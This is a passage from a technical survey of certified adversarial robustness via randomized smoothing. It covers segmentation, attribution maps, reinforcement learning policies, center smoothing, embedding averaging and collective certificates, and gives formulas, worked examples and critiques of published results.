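The diffusion model probably does worse on Cityscapes because it works on images of 256 × 256 pixels. A street scene has to shrink to 1/32 of its pixels and then expand again, which destroys small objects. Removing the noise gradually in many passes lowers accuracy on Cityscapes further, from 65% to 52% at σ = 0.5. A diffusion model given many passes tends to generate a plausible image instead of restoring the original, and in one example this removed a flower pot and a person reading. Even with a single pass, the denoiser increases the time per full-scale image from 93 to 131 seconds.

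The same method gave better results on medical images. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, tested it on chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. They measured the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. On one X-ray dataset at σ = 1, the certified score was 0.90 for the lungs and 0.87 for the heart, compared with 0.07 and 0.02 for SegCertify, and abstention fell from 24% to 12%. On skin lesions at σ = 0.25, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.85 and abstention fell from 7% to 3%.

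The comparison at σ = 1 favors the denoiser, because SegCertify used a network trained only on noise of σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify was slightly better on the X-rays. Small structures remain a problem for the denoiser too. Its score for the collarbones fell from 0.78 at σ = 0.25 to 0.28 at σ = 1. A radius that is useful for the lungs may therefore be too large for a thin bone in the same image.

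### Certified explanations

SegCertify can certify any output that assigns each pixel to one of a few classes, even if the base model is not a segmentation network. One such output comes from attribution methods, which try to explain a classifier's decision by scoring each pixel's contribution. A small attack can completely change these scores without changing the classifier's label.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) turns the scores into a map with two labels. A pixel is "important" if its score is among the top K% in the image and "unimportant" otherwise. SegCertify then guarantees that the more frequent label of each certified pixel stays the same under attack. Using labels avoids bounding the scores, which can have very different ranges for different methods.

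They tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images, 100 noisy runs and a radius of 0.10. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best when the methods scored the input pixels directly. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes, while LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Most other methods that work backward through the network, including plain gradients, had almost no certified pixels.

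Anani and colleagues also checked whether the certified pixels were in the right place. They combined four images of different classes into a grid and measured what share of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in the correct image. With K = 10%, RISE was almost perfect. Gradients computed at the network's last layer produced nearly the same grid pattern for every input, so they had very high certification rates but located the correct image no better than chance.

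The share of certified pixels can also be misleading when K is small. If a method ranked the pixels at random in every run, with K = 5%, each pixel would be unimportant in 95% of the runs, well above the threshold of 0.75. By the same calculation as for Cityscapes, SegCertify would certify about 44% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image as unimportant. Only the pixels certified as important are evidence that the method's ranking isn't random.

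### Noise shaped by similar images

All these methods add equally strong noise in every direction, so they protect against every small change, including many that would never occur naturally. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* instead adds noise only along the main directions in which similar images vary. For each input, the method computes these directions from the 500 nearest images in a dataset and adds more noise where the images vary more. On faces, this noise changes the smile, the hair or the skin tone instead of making the picture grainy.

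For segmentation, the method runs SegCertify with this noise. The test used 100 face images and a network that labels 19 parts, such as eyes, lips and hair. The network had not been trained on noise. Each cell gives the result for ordinary noise first and shaped noise second.

| σ | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90%, 94% | 0.61, 0.73 | 3.6%, 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 27%, 84% | 0.05, 0.57 | 40%, 14% |
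| 1.0 | 27%, 68% | 0.02, 0.36 | 9%, 31% |

The same σ means very different amounts of noise in the two columns. In the paper's classification experiment on faces, ordinary noise at σ = 1 had a typical length of 388, and shaped noise had a typical length of 60. When ordinary noise was reduced to the same length, its certified accuracy at σ = 1 was 47%, compared with 86% for shaped noise. Also restricting it to the directions used by the shaped noise raised its accuracy to 82%. Most of the advantage that remains at equal length therefore comes from leaving out the other directions, and only a little from varying the strength among the directions kept. There is no such control for segmentation.

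The certificate also covers a different set of changes, those inside an ellipsoid that extends in at most 500 directions, while a color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. An attacker who changes pixels freely will almost always leave the ellipsoid, however small the change, and the certificate then doesn't apply. The proof also assumes the noise shape computed for the original image. A system that receives only the altered image would find different neighbors and use different noise, so the guarantee doesn't hold for it. The method can measure how stable a segmentation is under natural variation around a known image, but it doesn't replace SegCertify as a defense against attacks.

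## Certifying each action of a reinforcement learning policy

A reinforcement learning policy usually outputs a single action that helps determine the situation it faces next, unlike a segmentation network, which labels many pixels at once without affecting the next image.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and its policy chooses an action, such as moving a paddle up. The game then advances and returns a reward, a number that might be 1 for winning a point and 0 otherwise. The goal is to collect as much total reward as possible in an episode, which is one run of the game from start to finish.

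Many policies choose actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterward. A neural network estimates the Q-value of each action from the observation, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Attacks on what the agent observes

The attacker alters the agent's observations but not the environment. In Pong, for example, the attacker slightly changes the image the agent receives without moving the ball, so the harm comes from the agent's response. Wu and colleagues let the attacker change every observation in an episode, each by an L2 distance of at most ε. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes attacks that make the agent more likely to choose the worst available action. Researchers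 usually model this threat as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that an optimal robust policy may not exist in this model.

Small changes to its observations can make a policy fail. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot saw only its surroundings, encoded as zeros and ones. On clean observations, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals. An attack that changed each number by at most 0.2 reduced that share to 2.5%, because one robot's wrong turn blocked the others.

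### The case for certifying every step

The simplest certificate for a policy guarantees that the action stays the same under attack. An agent can check it immediately, without knowing how the episode will continue, even if it sees only the attacked observation. If the certified radius at that observation is larger than the attack bound ε, the true observation lies within the radius, so the smoothed policy would choose the same action for both.

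If an attack changes no actions, it can't change the reward. The first action is the same as without the attack, so the game moves to the same next state, where the second action is also the same, and so on to the end. In a game with chance events, the probability of each outcome stays the same. This argument requires a certificate at every step. Wu and colleagues also have methods that bound the total reward when some actions change.

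### Averaging the Q-values

In CROP, Wu and colleagues average each action's Q-value over noisy copies of the observation and take the action with the highest average. Suppose the network's outputs always lie between l and u, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up. The certified radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − l)/(u − l)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − l)/(u − l))).

This is the formula for the classifier's radius with a known runner-up class, with the scaled averages in place of the two probabilities. The substitution is valid because the basic inequality also holds for averages of functions with values between 0 and 1.

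Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two averages are 7 and 5. If the outputs range from 0 to 10, the scaled values are 0.7 and 0.5 and the radius is 0.026. If they range from 4 to 8, the scaled values are 0.75 and 0.25 and the radius is 0.067.

The range therefore matters a great deal, but it is not known in advance for a Q-network. Wu and colleagues estimate it by playing sample episodes and recording the lowest and highest Q-values. They then clip the network's outputs to this range, so any value above u becomes u and any below l becomes l. The certificate holds for this clipped network even if the original network can produce values outside the range.

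CROP uses the clipped values to choose the action as well as to compute the radius, so the radius holds even if the sampled range is too narrow. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, object that the true range may be much wider than the sampled one, which would make the radius too large. That objection would apply if the agent acted on unclipped values. In CROP, a range that is too narrow leads to worse decisions instead. If u is 6, two actions with values 7 and 6.5 are both clipped to 6, so the policy may choose the worse one.

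CROP uses 10,000 noisy copies per step and accounts for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of the outputs. At 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2% of the range, which lowers the radius in the first example from 0.026 to 0.023. This confidence applies to a single bound, but an episode of 500 steps needs at least 1,000 bounds. A 95% confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold would require a margin of 2.2% of the range, lowering the radius to 0.020.

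Unlike a classifier, a policy can't abstain when the samples don't clearly favor one option, so CROP always takes the action with the highest sampled average, even if it can't certify that action. If an attack is just inside the certified radius, the samples may favor the wrong action, so an agent that relies on samples needs some extra margin.

### Counting votes instead

Averaging has the same weakness here as it does for box coordinates. In the first example, the radius would be 0.026 even if every noisy copy gave exactly 7 and 5. The range has to cover both winning and losing positions, while the values of two actions in the same position often differ only slightly.

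Sun and colleagues find the best action for each noisy copy and take a majority vote, which turns the policy into an ordinary smoothed classifier with no range to estimate. If all 10,000 copies give the same action, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.225 at σ = 0.1, about ten times the 0.023 from averaging. However, the vote doesn't account for how much better or worse an action is. An action that is slightly better in 60% of the copies and disastrous in the other 40% wins the vote, but it would probably have a lower average value than the alternative.

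Sun and colleagues also found that smoothing an existing agent can make it play much worse. They tested agents on the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner and scaled the rewards so that an ordinary agent scored 1. Without any attack, smoothing reduced the ordinary agent's score to 0.42 and reduced the score of an agent trained for robustness from 0.93 to 0.31. Their own agent, S-DQN, puts a denoising network in front of the Q-network and scored between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on how they trained it. S-DQN's noise level on Pong was 0.1. If the older agents had the same noise, the comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.03 for that game.

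S-DQN uses only 100 noisy copies per step, which limits the radius to a maximum of about 1.16σ. The exact confidence limit that Cohen and colleagues use for classifiers would raise that maximum to 1.89σ using the same 100 copies.

### Which training methods give stable actions

Wu and colleagues compared nine ways of training a Q-network, including ordinary training, training on noisy or attacked observations, and methods that penalize the network if a small change could alter its decision. They charted six of the methods for Freeway and Pong, and all nine for two simpler environments.

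In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, RadialRL had the largest radius at every noise level up to σ = 1.0 and reached 1.6. It trains the network against a bound on the worst-case loss. Two versions of SA-MDP, which penalizes changes in the preferred action, exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4.0. An attack of size 2.0 can change a hundred pixel values by 51 brightness steps each. With ordinary, noisy or adversarial training, the radius stayed small and more noise only made the agent play worse.

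The large radii in Freeway may be partly due to the game itself. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so noise with σ = 4.0 hides nearly everything in a single image, yet the three robust agents lost no reward. An agent can also score points by always moving the chicken forward, and a policy that ignores its observations in this way would have a perfect certificate.

Pong is much harder to certify. Most of the methods work well only at noise levels of about 0.01 to 0.03, where 10,000 samples can't certify a radius above 0.07. An attack of that size, spread evenly over a hundred pixel values, changes each by less than two brightness steps. One version of SA-MDP did best on Pong.

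The ranking changed again in the simpler environments. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole using four measurements, CARRL overtook most other methods as the noise increased. CARRL calculates a guaranteed minimum for each action's Q-value and takes the action with the highest minimum. This calculation is practical only for small inputs. In Highway, a driving simulation, CARRL did best at low noise, while a version of SA-MDP tolerated the widest range of noise levels.

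The radius also varies within an episode. In Pong, it rises and falls with each point:

1. The ball flies toward the opponent, and the radius is small.
2. The opponent returns the ball, and the radius gradually grows.
3. The ball approaches the agent's paddle and bounces back, and the radius rises quickly.
4. The opponent misses, the ball disappears, and the radius drops sharply.

Wu and colleagues explain this by how much the choice of action matters in each state. When the ball is close, the right move is worth far more than the wrong one, so the Q-values are far apart. When there is no ball to hit, all actions are worth about the same, and a tiny attack can change which one has the highest Q-value. They suggest that training could focus on the vulnerable states, but in Pong these are mostly states where a changed action does little harm. The share of certified steps can therefore make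 a policy look less safe than it is.

Certification is too slow to use during play. The 10,000 runs for one step take 2 to 9 seconds on a graphics card, and certifying ten episodes of 500 steps takes 2.5 to 12.5 hours.

### Several agents at once

A team of agents takes several actions at every step. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) certifies teams in which each agent acts on its own observation and all agents share one reward.

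The team's combined action can be treated as a single label, but it recurs less often than any one agent's action. Suppose each of four agents independently keeps its usual action in 80% of the noisy runs and switches to one fixed alternative in the rest. The combined action then recurs in only 41% of the runs, and its radius of 0.52σ limits the total change to all four observations. Certifying the agents separately allows a change of up to 0.84σ to each observation.

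Mu and colleagues therefore count votes and compute a radius separately for each agent. The radius for the whole step is the smallest of these. As with the pixels of a segmentation map, the difficulty is the number of tests. Four agents acting over 100 steps need 400 tests.

Testing each of N agents at level α/N would make a false certificate unlikely at any given step, but Mu and colleagues consider this too strict. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/N, and certifies the agents with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of certificates that are false, whereas the Holm correction in SegCertify limits the chance of even one false certificate. A few false certificates may be acceptable among the millions in a segmentation map, but one agent's wrong action can block the whole team, as it did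 with Ahmed's robots.

Before sorting the p-values, Mu and colleagues multiply each one by the agent's importance, so that agents whose actions matter more need stronger evidence. An agent's importance is the difference between the team's Q-value for the current actions and its average Q-value when that agent's action varies as it does under noise. But importance is measured in units of reward, so halving all the rewards would halve every weighted p-value and certify more agents without any new evidence. An agent with an importance of 0.1 can pass with a p-value ten times the normal limit. The weighted procedure therefore no longer guarantees the stated error rate.

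The radius for the step also excludes agents that fail the test, so an attack within that radius can still change their actions and alter the rest of the episode.

Mu and colleagues tested the method on two small games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four, using 10,000 noisy copies per step. In Checkers, the two agents had similar radii when trained with QMIX, which combines the agents' values through a neural network, but one had a much larger radius than the other when they were trained with VDN, which adds the values. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent rely on a simple strategy once its partner has learned a useful one.

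Ahmed uses the certified radius only as a training signal. Adding it to adversarial training raised the robots' success rate under the worst attack tested from 59.2% to 77.5%, and the success rate on clean observations was 95.0%. These results are not certified because the deployed policy adds no noise and takes no vote.

### Continuous actions

Robots often need continuous actions, such as the torque on each joint. A tiny change in the observation usually changes a torque slightly, so no certificate can guarantee exactly the same action. Wu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that their methods would also work for policies that output actions directly, but they tested only Q-networks.

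Sun and colleagues have since used median smoothing to bound continuous actions. Their agent, S-PPO, takes the median of each action coordinate over the noisy copies, and the percentile certificate confines that coordinate to an interval. They trained S-PPO with the smoothing in place and tested it on two simulated walking robots, Walker and Hopper. On clean observations, it scored 0.93 on a scaled reward, compared with 0.87 for the same algorithm without smoothing and 0.78 with smoothing added only after training. The clustered smoothing of a drone's controller also certifies a region for each continuous action.

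Unlike certificates that each action is unchanged, these intervals don't combine into a guarantee for the whole episode. A slightly different torque puts the robot in a slightly different position, so its next true observation differs from the one in the clean episode. The certificate computed for the clean episode covers the attacker's change to the observation but not this displacement, which can grow from step to step.

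*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for robots that use cameras to follow spoken or written instructions, but without Gaussian noise and against a different attack, in which the attacker can replace everything inside a small square of the image. The defense covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole square wherever it is. It certifies an action computed under one mask only if adding any second mask changes the action by no more than a tolerance, which Lu and colleagues set using clean episodes. One of the second masks must hide the attack, so the certified action is close to one that the attacker could not influence. If every action in an episode passes, this holds at every step of the path the robot actually took. Concluding that the robot also completes its task requires a further assumption that actions this close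 to the masked predictions are good enough to succeed.

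## Bounding the distance between whole outputs: center smoothing

If an attack moves each edge of a face detector's box by a few pixels, the box still covers the face, and most users would call the result unchanged. Separate intervals for each component of the output don't capture this kind of similarity. Suppose a program reconstructs a photograph with a certified interval of ±5% in brightness for every pixel. An attack could slightly brighten the whole picture or draw a faint extra shape on it, and either result could stay within these intervals.

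Certifying the output as a whole also simplifies the statistics. SegCertify needs 2,097,152 tests for one street scene, and they share a single allowed failure probability. A statement about the whole output, such as "this map differs from that one by at most 5%", needs only one test. The outputs don't need a fixed layout either; for example, two sets of boxes can be compared by the area they cover, whatever order the detector lists them in.

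Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, provides a guarantee of this kind for any output that has a suitable distance d.

### Two balls that must share a point

A ball of radius r around an output z contains every output within distance r of z. If the outputs are images, it contains all images sufficiently similar to z. The smoothed model returns the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs. Outputs outside this ball can be arbitrarily far away without affecting the center.

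Let c be the center for the clean input and c′ the center for an attacked one. Suppose we have found a radius R such that, after any attack of size at most ε, the ball of radius R around c still holds more than half of the noisy outputs. The proof that c′ lies within 2R of c takes four steps:

1. The ball around c holds more than half of the attacked input's noisy outputs, and the smallest ball around c′ holds at least half of them.
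2. The two shares add up to more than 1, so the balls have at least one output y in common.
3. The ball around c′ has a radius of at most R, because it is the smallest one that holds half of these outputs and the ball around c already holds more than half.
4. By the triangle inequality, the distance from c to c′ is at most the distance from c to y plus the distance from y to c′, which is at most R + R.

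The basic inequality gives R. If the noisy outputs for the clean input lie within R of c with probability above Φ(ε/σ), the probability stays above one half after the attack. R can therefore be found by measuring the distances from c to the clean input's noisy outputs and taking the distance at the Φ(ε/σ) percentile.

No proof can improve the factor of 2 in general. Suppose the noisy outputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. Every interval of width 500 in that range holds half of them, so the center could be anywhere from 250 to 750. If it is 250, an attack that makes high outputs slightly more common moves it to about 750, a distance of about 500, which is twice the ball's radius.

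### A version that a computer can run

For many distances, finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete, which in practice makes it too slow for large samples. Kumar and Goldstein approximate it in the following procedure:

1. Run the base model on n noisy copies of the input, 10,000 in most experiments. For each output, compute the median of its distances to all the others, and choose the output with the lowest median as the center.
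2. Run the model on n new copies and check that about half of the outputs fall in the ball around this center. Abstain if too few do.
3. To certify, run the model on m more copies, usually 1,000,000, and sort the outputs by their distance from the center. Set R to the distance at a position slightly above the required percentile.
4. Report 3R as the bound.

The bound rises from 2R to 3R because the chosen center may be worse than the best one. If the smallest ball holding at least half of the outputs has radius r, any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any of them also holds at least half. The output with the lowest median distance needs a radius of at most 2r too. In the proof, the ball around c′ can therefore have a radius of 2R instead of R. For some distances, such as L2, better approximations can bring the factor close to 2 again.

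Unlike percentile smoothing and averaging, this procedure always returns an output that the base model produced. For the pedestrian walking toward the fountain, it returns one of the forecasts on the left, the more common side. The certificate is still weak here because the ball doesn't contain enough forecasts until it reaches those on the right.

A smoothed classifier abstains when its noisy outputs disagree. In center smoothing, disagreement makes R larger instead, because some ball always holds half of the outputs, and the abstention check in step 2 guards only against an unlucky sample. The certificate also holds when computed from the attacked input, since the clean input is within ε of it. A user who has only the attacked input can therefore bound the distance between its output and the output for the original.

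### The share of outputs the ball must hold

Because the centers come from samples, their balls may hold slightly less than half of all possible outputs. Kumar and Goldstein allow for this with a margin Δ, usually 0.05. The ball around c′ may hold as little as ½ − Δ, so the ball around c must keep more than ½ + Δ after the attack. On the clean input it must hold a share of

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ).

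Estimating R from m samples requires a second correction. The algorithm takes the distance at the percentile

q = p + √(ln(1/α₂)/(2m)),

where α₂ is the allowed failure probability of this step. With α₂ = 0.005 and another 0.005 for choosing the center, the certificate has a confidence level of 99%. The table gives the required shares.

| ε/σ | Exact center | With Δ = 0.05 | With 1,000,000 samples | With 10,000 samples |
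|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 73.4% | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 2.5 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% | impossible |

At ε/σ = 2 with 10,000 samples, the ball must contain all but the four or five most distant outputs, so a few outliers determine R. At a ratio of about 2.01, q exceeds 1 and the procedure fails. With a million samples, this limit rises to about 2.8.

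The second correction is larger than it needs to be because it comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers every percentile at once, while the certificate uses only one. The binomial calculation that Chiang and colleagues use for percentile smoothing would lower the 99.95% to about 98.7% and raise the limit for 10,000 samples to a ratio of about 3.1.

### Which distances qualify

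The proof requires the distance to be symmetric and to satisfy the triangle inequality. If a distance is asymmetric, one can instead use the sum or the maximum of its values in the two directions. The proof allows two different outputs to have a distance of zero. For example, total variation distance subtracts one image from another and adds up the differences between neighboring pixels of the result, so it ignores a uniform change in brightness.

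Center smoothing also works when the triangle inequality holds only approximately, meaning that the distance from a to c is at most γ times the sum of the distances from a to b and from b to c, for some fixed γ. With the exact center, the bound is then 2γR. In the computable version, the bound is γ(1 + 2γ)R because the inequality is used twice, once to compare two outputs in the smallest ball and once in the final step.

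This matters for LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgments of how similar two images look. LPIPS is a weighted sum of squared differences between a neural network's internal values for the two images. Squared distances satisfy the relaxed inequality with γ = 2, so the bound is 10R instead of 3R. Taking the square root of LPIPS first would tighten the bound slightly. The root satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality, so its bound is 3√R, which gives 9R when squared.

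Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, also has γ = 2. The angle itself satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality. Kumar and Goldstein also ran experiments using the angle as the distance and found the same trends as with total variation distance.

### Face boxes, generated images and autoencoders

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on three kinds of output, with 50 random examples in each test. They report the median bound over these examples, so up to half of them may have weaker certificates. Each example took one to three minutes on a single graphics card.

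The clearest result is for MTCNN, a face detector, on the CelebA collection of portraits. The distance was 1 − IoU, which satisfies the triangle inequality. For attack sizes from 0.1 to 0.5 and ε/σ = 2, the median bound stayed below 0.2, so for a typical portrait, the box under attack must have an IoU of at least 0.8 with the original box. This means the attack can't make the box disappear, because a missing box counts as zero overlap.

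This test used 10,000 samples for the certificate, so it was at the limit of what the method can do. A bound of 0.2 means R is below 0.067, so nearly all of the 10,000 noisy boxes must have overlapped the central one by more than 93%. The detector was already very stable under noise, and it had only one prominent object to find.

The second test used BigGAN, a network that generates a picture from a latent vector, a list of 128 numbers that determines what the picture shows. The attacker changes this vector to try to make the network generate a quite different picture. Center smoothing adds noise to the same vector and uses LPIPS to compare the generated pictures.

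Storing thousands of pictures and comparing every pair would take too much memory and time. A variant of the algorithm therefore draws about 30 candidate centers and compares each with every picture in a separate sample, processed in batches. Each candidate has a better than even chance of lying in the smallest ball, so the probability that all 30 lie outside it is below one in a billion. With the 2,000 pictures sampled in this test, the variant needs 60,000 comparisons instead of about 2 million.

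The attack sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. That is small even for a latent vector, since 128 standard normal numbers have a typical length of about 11. The factor of 10 made the bound grow faster with the attack size than in the other tests, although the smoothed pictures looked much like the originals. (The paper gives Δ as 0.8 for this test, which must be a misprint because Δ can't exceed 0.5.)

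The third group of tests used autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, and networks that reconstruct an image from 256 measurements. In the second kind of test, the attacker changes the measurements. The images were handwritten digits and small color photographs, and the attack sizes ranged from 0.2 to 1.0.

For L2 distance, Kumar and Goldstein compared their results with an earlier bound for the average of the noisy outputs. At ε/σ = 2, that bound is 19.0 for the digits and 37.7 for the photographs, whatever the input. Center smoothing gave a smaller bound at every attack size. The comparison favors it somewhat, because the earlier bound uses only the range of possible outputs, while center smoothing measures how much the outputs vary around the particular input.

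In all these tests, a higher ratio of attack size to noise level gave tighter bounds. For a fixed attack, a higher ratio means less noise, which brings the outputs closer together. The ball must also hold a larger share of the outputs, but for images this enlarges it only slightly. If the errors in 784 pixels are independent and equally large, nearly all noisy outputs lie at about the same distance from the center, so raising the required share from 87.0% to 98.3% increases R by less than 3%.

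### Why the bound can be loose

Center smoothing works with many kinds of output, but its bounds are looser as a result. In the earlier example of normal outputs around 500 with a standard deviation of 5, percentile smoothing gives an interval of ±5 at ε/σ = 1. The exact center has a bound of ±14, and the computable version, with Δ = 0.05, has a bound of about ±23.

The bound also doesn't shrink to zero as the attack does. However small the attack, the ball must hold half of the outputs, so R can't be less than their median distance from the center. In the same example, the bound for the exact center never falls below ±6.7, while the interval from percentile smoothing becomes arbitrarily narrow as the attack shrinks.

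The problem is worse with many output components. For example, if a model returns a 784-pixel image unchanged, an attack of size 0.5 moves its output by exactly 0.5. If the noise level is also 0.5, the noisy outputs lie about 14 from the center, and the certified bound, 2R, is about 29. An all-black and an all-white image are only 28 apart, so the certificate doesn't rule out any output image.

A useful bound therefore depends on a base model that removes noise. The autoencoders did this partly because Kumar and Goldstein trained them on noisy images. Without that training, the bounds were worse but still excluded some outputs. Smoothing can't always make up for a base model that is unstable. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) points out that averaging over noise leaves a linear reconstruction method unchanged, because the effects of the noise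 cancel. Center smoothing with L2 distance doesn't change a linear method either, because the exact center of its outputs is the original output.

### Small change and small error

As with classifiers, the most important limit is that the certificate bounds how much the output can change, not how far it is from the correct output. A reconstruction program that returned the same blurred digit for every input would have a perfect bound of zero. The "smoothing error" in the experiments doesn't measure correctness either, because it is the distance between the smoothed output and the base model's output.

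If the correct answer is known, the triangle inequality bounds the error under attack by the error on the clean input plus the certified change. Suppose the smoothed face box overlaps the true one by 90% on the clean image, a distance of 0.1. If the certified change is at most 0.2, the distance from the true box under attack is at most 0.3, so the overlap is at least 70%.

Even a small certified change can matter, because two scans may be very close in total variation distance when only one shows a small tumor. For segmentation, the distance can be the number of pixels that change label, and center smoothing is then an alternative to collective certificates.

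### Forces in molecules and maps of explanations

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) applies center smoothing to networks that predict the force on every atom in a molecule. If the molecule rotates, the forces should rotate with it. Center smoothing preserves this property because rotation doesn't change the distances between outputs and the noise is equally strong in every direction. Taking the median of each coordinate generally doesn't preserve it, because the result depends on the choice of axes.

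The certificate therefore also covers an attacker who shifts the atoms slightly and then rotates or moves the whole molecule by any amount. Once the rotation is undone, the predicted forces still lie within the bound.

On eight molecules, the average certified bound on the change in the forces predicted by a network called DimeNet++ was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average test error. However, the guarantee only covers atoms moving by a combined distance of at most 2 femtometers, and the atoms in a molecule are typically about 100,000 femtometers apart. Schuchardt and colleagues describe the guarantee as protection against measurement and simulation errors more than against malicious attacks. The bounds grew roughly in proportion to the noise level, so at a hundred times the noise they would be well above the test error.

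SphereNet was more accurate than SchNet, but its certified stability was worse. Its test errors were 0.45 to 1.4, compared with 0.51 to 1.89 for SchNet in the same units of force. Its certified changes were 0.35 to 1.61, compared with only 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet.

Center smoothing gave no useful guarantee for attribution maps, which explain a classifier's decision. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, tested it on handwritten digits with ε/σ = 1 and cosine distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. The bound was 1.207 for an attack size of 0.1 and 1.998 for 0.5. Even the smaller bound allows a map unrelated to the original. The bounds are loose partly because cosine distance satisfies only a relaxed triangle inequality. Measuring the angle between the maps instead would have avoided this relaxation.

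### Averaging embeddings

For embeddings, a common kind of output, a simple average works better than a center. An embedding is a list of numbers that describes an image, and similar images get nearby lists. Nobody looks at the embedding itself, so it doesn't matter if the network could never produce the average. Many networks also scale their embeddings to length 1, which gives them the limited range that averaging requires.

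Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, proved that if no embedding is longer than F, an attack of size ε moves the average by at most

2F(Φ(ε/(2σ)) − Φ(−ε/(2σ))).

The bound is tight and doesn't depend on the number of components. For small attacks and F = 1, it is about 0.8ε/σ. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) derived the same rate separately in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*.

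Unlike the face detector's certificate, this one can lead to a statement about correctness. An image search compares the query's embedding with those of a labeled collection and returns the nearest image. Let the margin be the distance to the nearest image of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest image of the right class. If the query's embedding moves by less than half the margin, the search still returns an image of the right class. The certified radius is

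2σΦ⁻¹(½ + margin/(8F)).

For F = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.31σ. The margin can't exceed 2F, so the radius can't exceed 1.35σ, however many samples one draws.

Pautov and colleagues use the same idea to classify images from only a few examples per class. They average the embeddings of each class's examples into a prototype and give a new image the label of the nearest prototype. The certified radius follows from the distance to the boundary where another prototype becomes equally close. Their published formula divides by the squared distance between the two prototypes, but it should divide by the distance itself. It should also cover every other prototype, not only the second-closest, because the boundary with a more distant prototype can be nearer.

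These bounds for the average use only the maximum length of an embedding, so a stable network gets no credit for its stability. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, add that information. They take the cosine between the embedding of the clean image and that of each noisy copy, and rescale its average to a score S between 0 and 1. The basic inequality for averages then shows that the cosine between the clean embedding and the smoothed embedding of the attacked image is at least

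2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. If the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of 0.99 and ε/σ = 1, the guaranteed cosine is 0.88. The bound based on length alone would allow it to fall to about 0.63.

The certificate has no factor of 3 because the clean embedding is a fixed reference point, so the proof doesn't need two overlapping balls. Xia and colleagues raise S by putting a denoiser before the network and a small correcting network after it, without retraining the original network. Their certificate also applies to classification and image search that compare embeddings by cosine similarity. It doesn't by itself bound changes in the text that a language model writes from the embedding, since a small change in the embedding can still lead to a different sentence.

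## Counting how many predictions one attack can change

Like center smoothing, separate certificates for each pixel, such as those from SegCertify, can limit how many pixels of a segmentation map an attack relabels. The limit comes from calculating how many of these certificates a single attack can defeat.

### One attacked input for all predictions

Suppose two pixels at opposite corners of a photograph each have a certified radius of 0.25, and the attack size is 0.3. Neither pixel is certified at that size, so adding up the separate certificates gives a count of zero. This count assumes a different perturbed image for each pixel, but the network receives only one image. An attack on either pixel may need most of its length near that pixel's corner, so a single attack of size 0.3 may be unable to change both predictions.

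*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) calls this sum the naive certificate. It replaces the sum with the first collective certificate, a lower bound on the number of predictions that stay unchanged under one shared attack.

To compare the two, let yₙ be the model's nth prediction for the clean input x, and let Hₙ be the set of inputs for which a separate certificate guarantees that this prediction is still yₙ. If x′ ranges over all inputs within distance ε of x, then

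min over x′ of #{n : prediction n for x′ is yₙ}
≥ min over x′ of #{n : x′ is in Hₙ}
≥ #{n : every x′ is in Hₙ}.

The first line is the true number of predictions left unchanged by the worst attack, which nobody can compute for a large network. The second is the collective certificate. It uses one x′ for all predictions but counts a prediction as changed as soon as x′ leaves Hₙ, even if the label would stay the same. The third is the naive count, which uses a separate worst-case x′ for each prediction.

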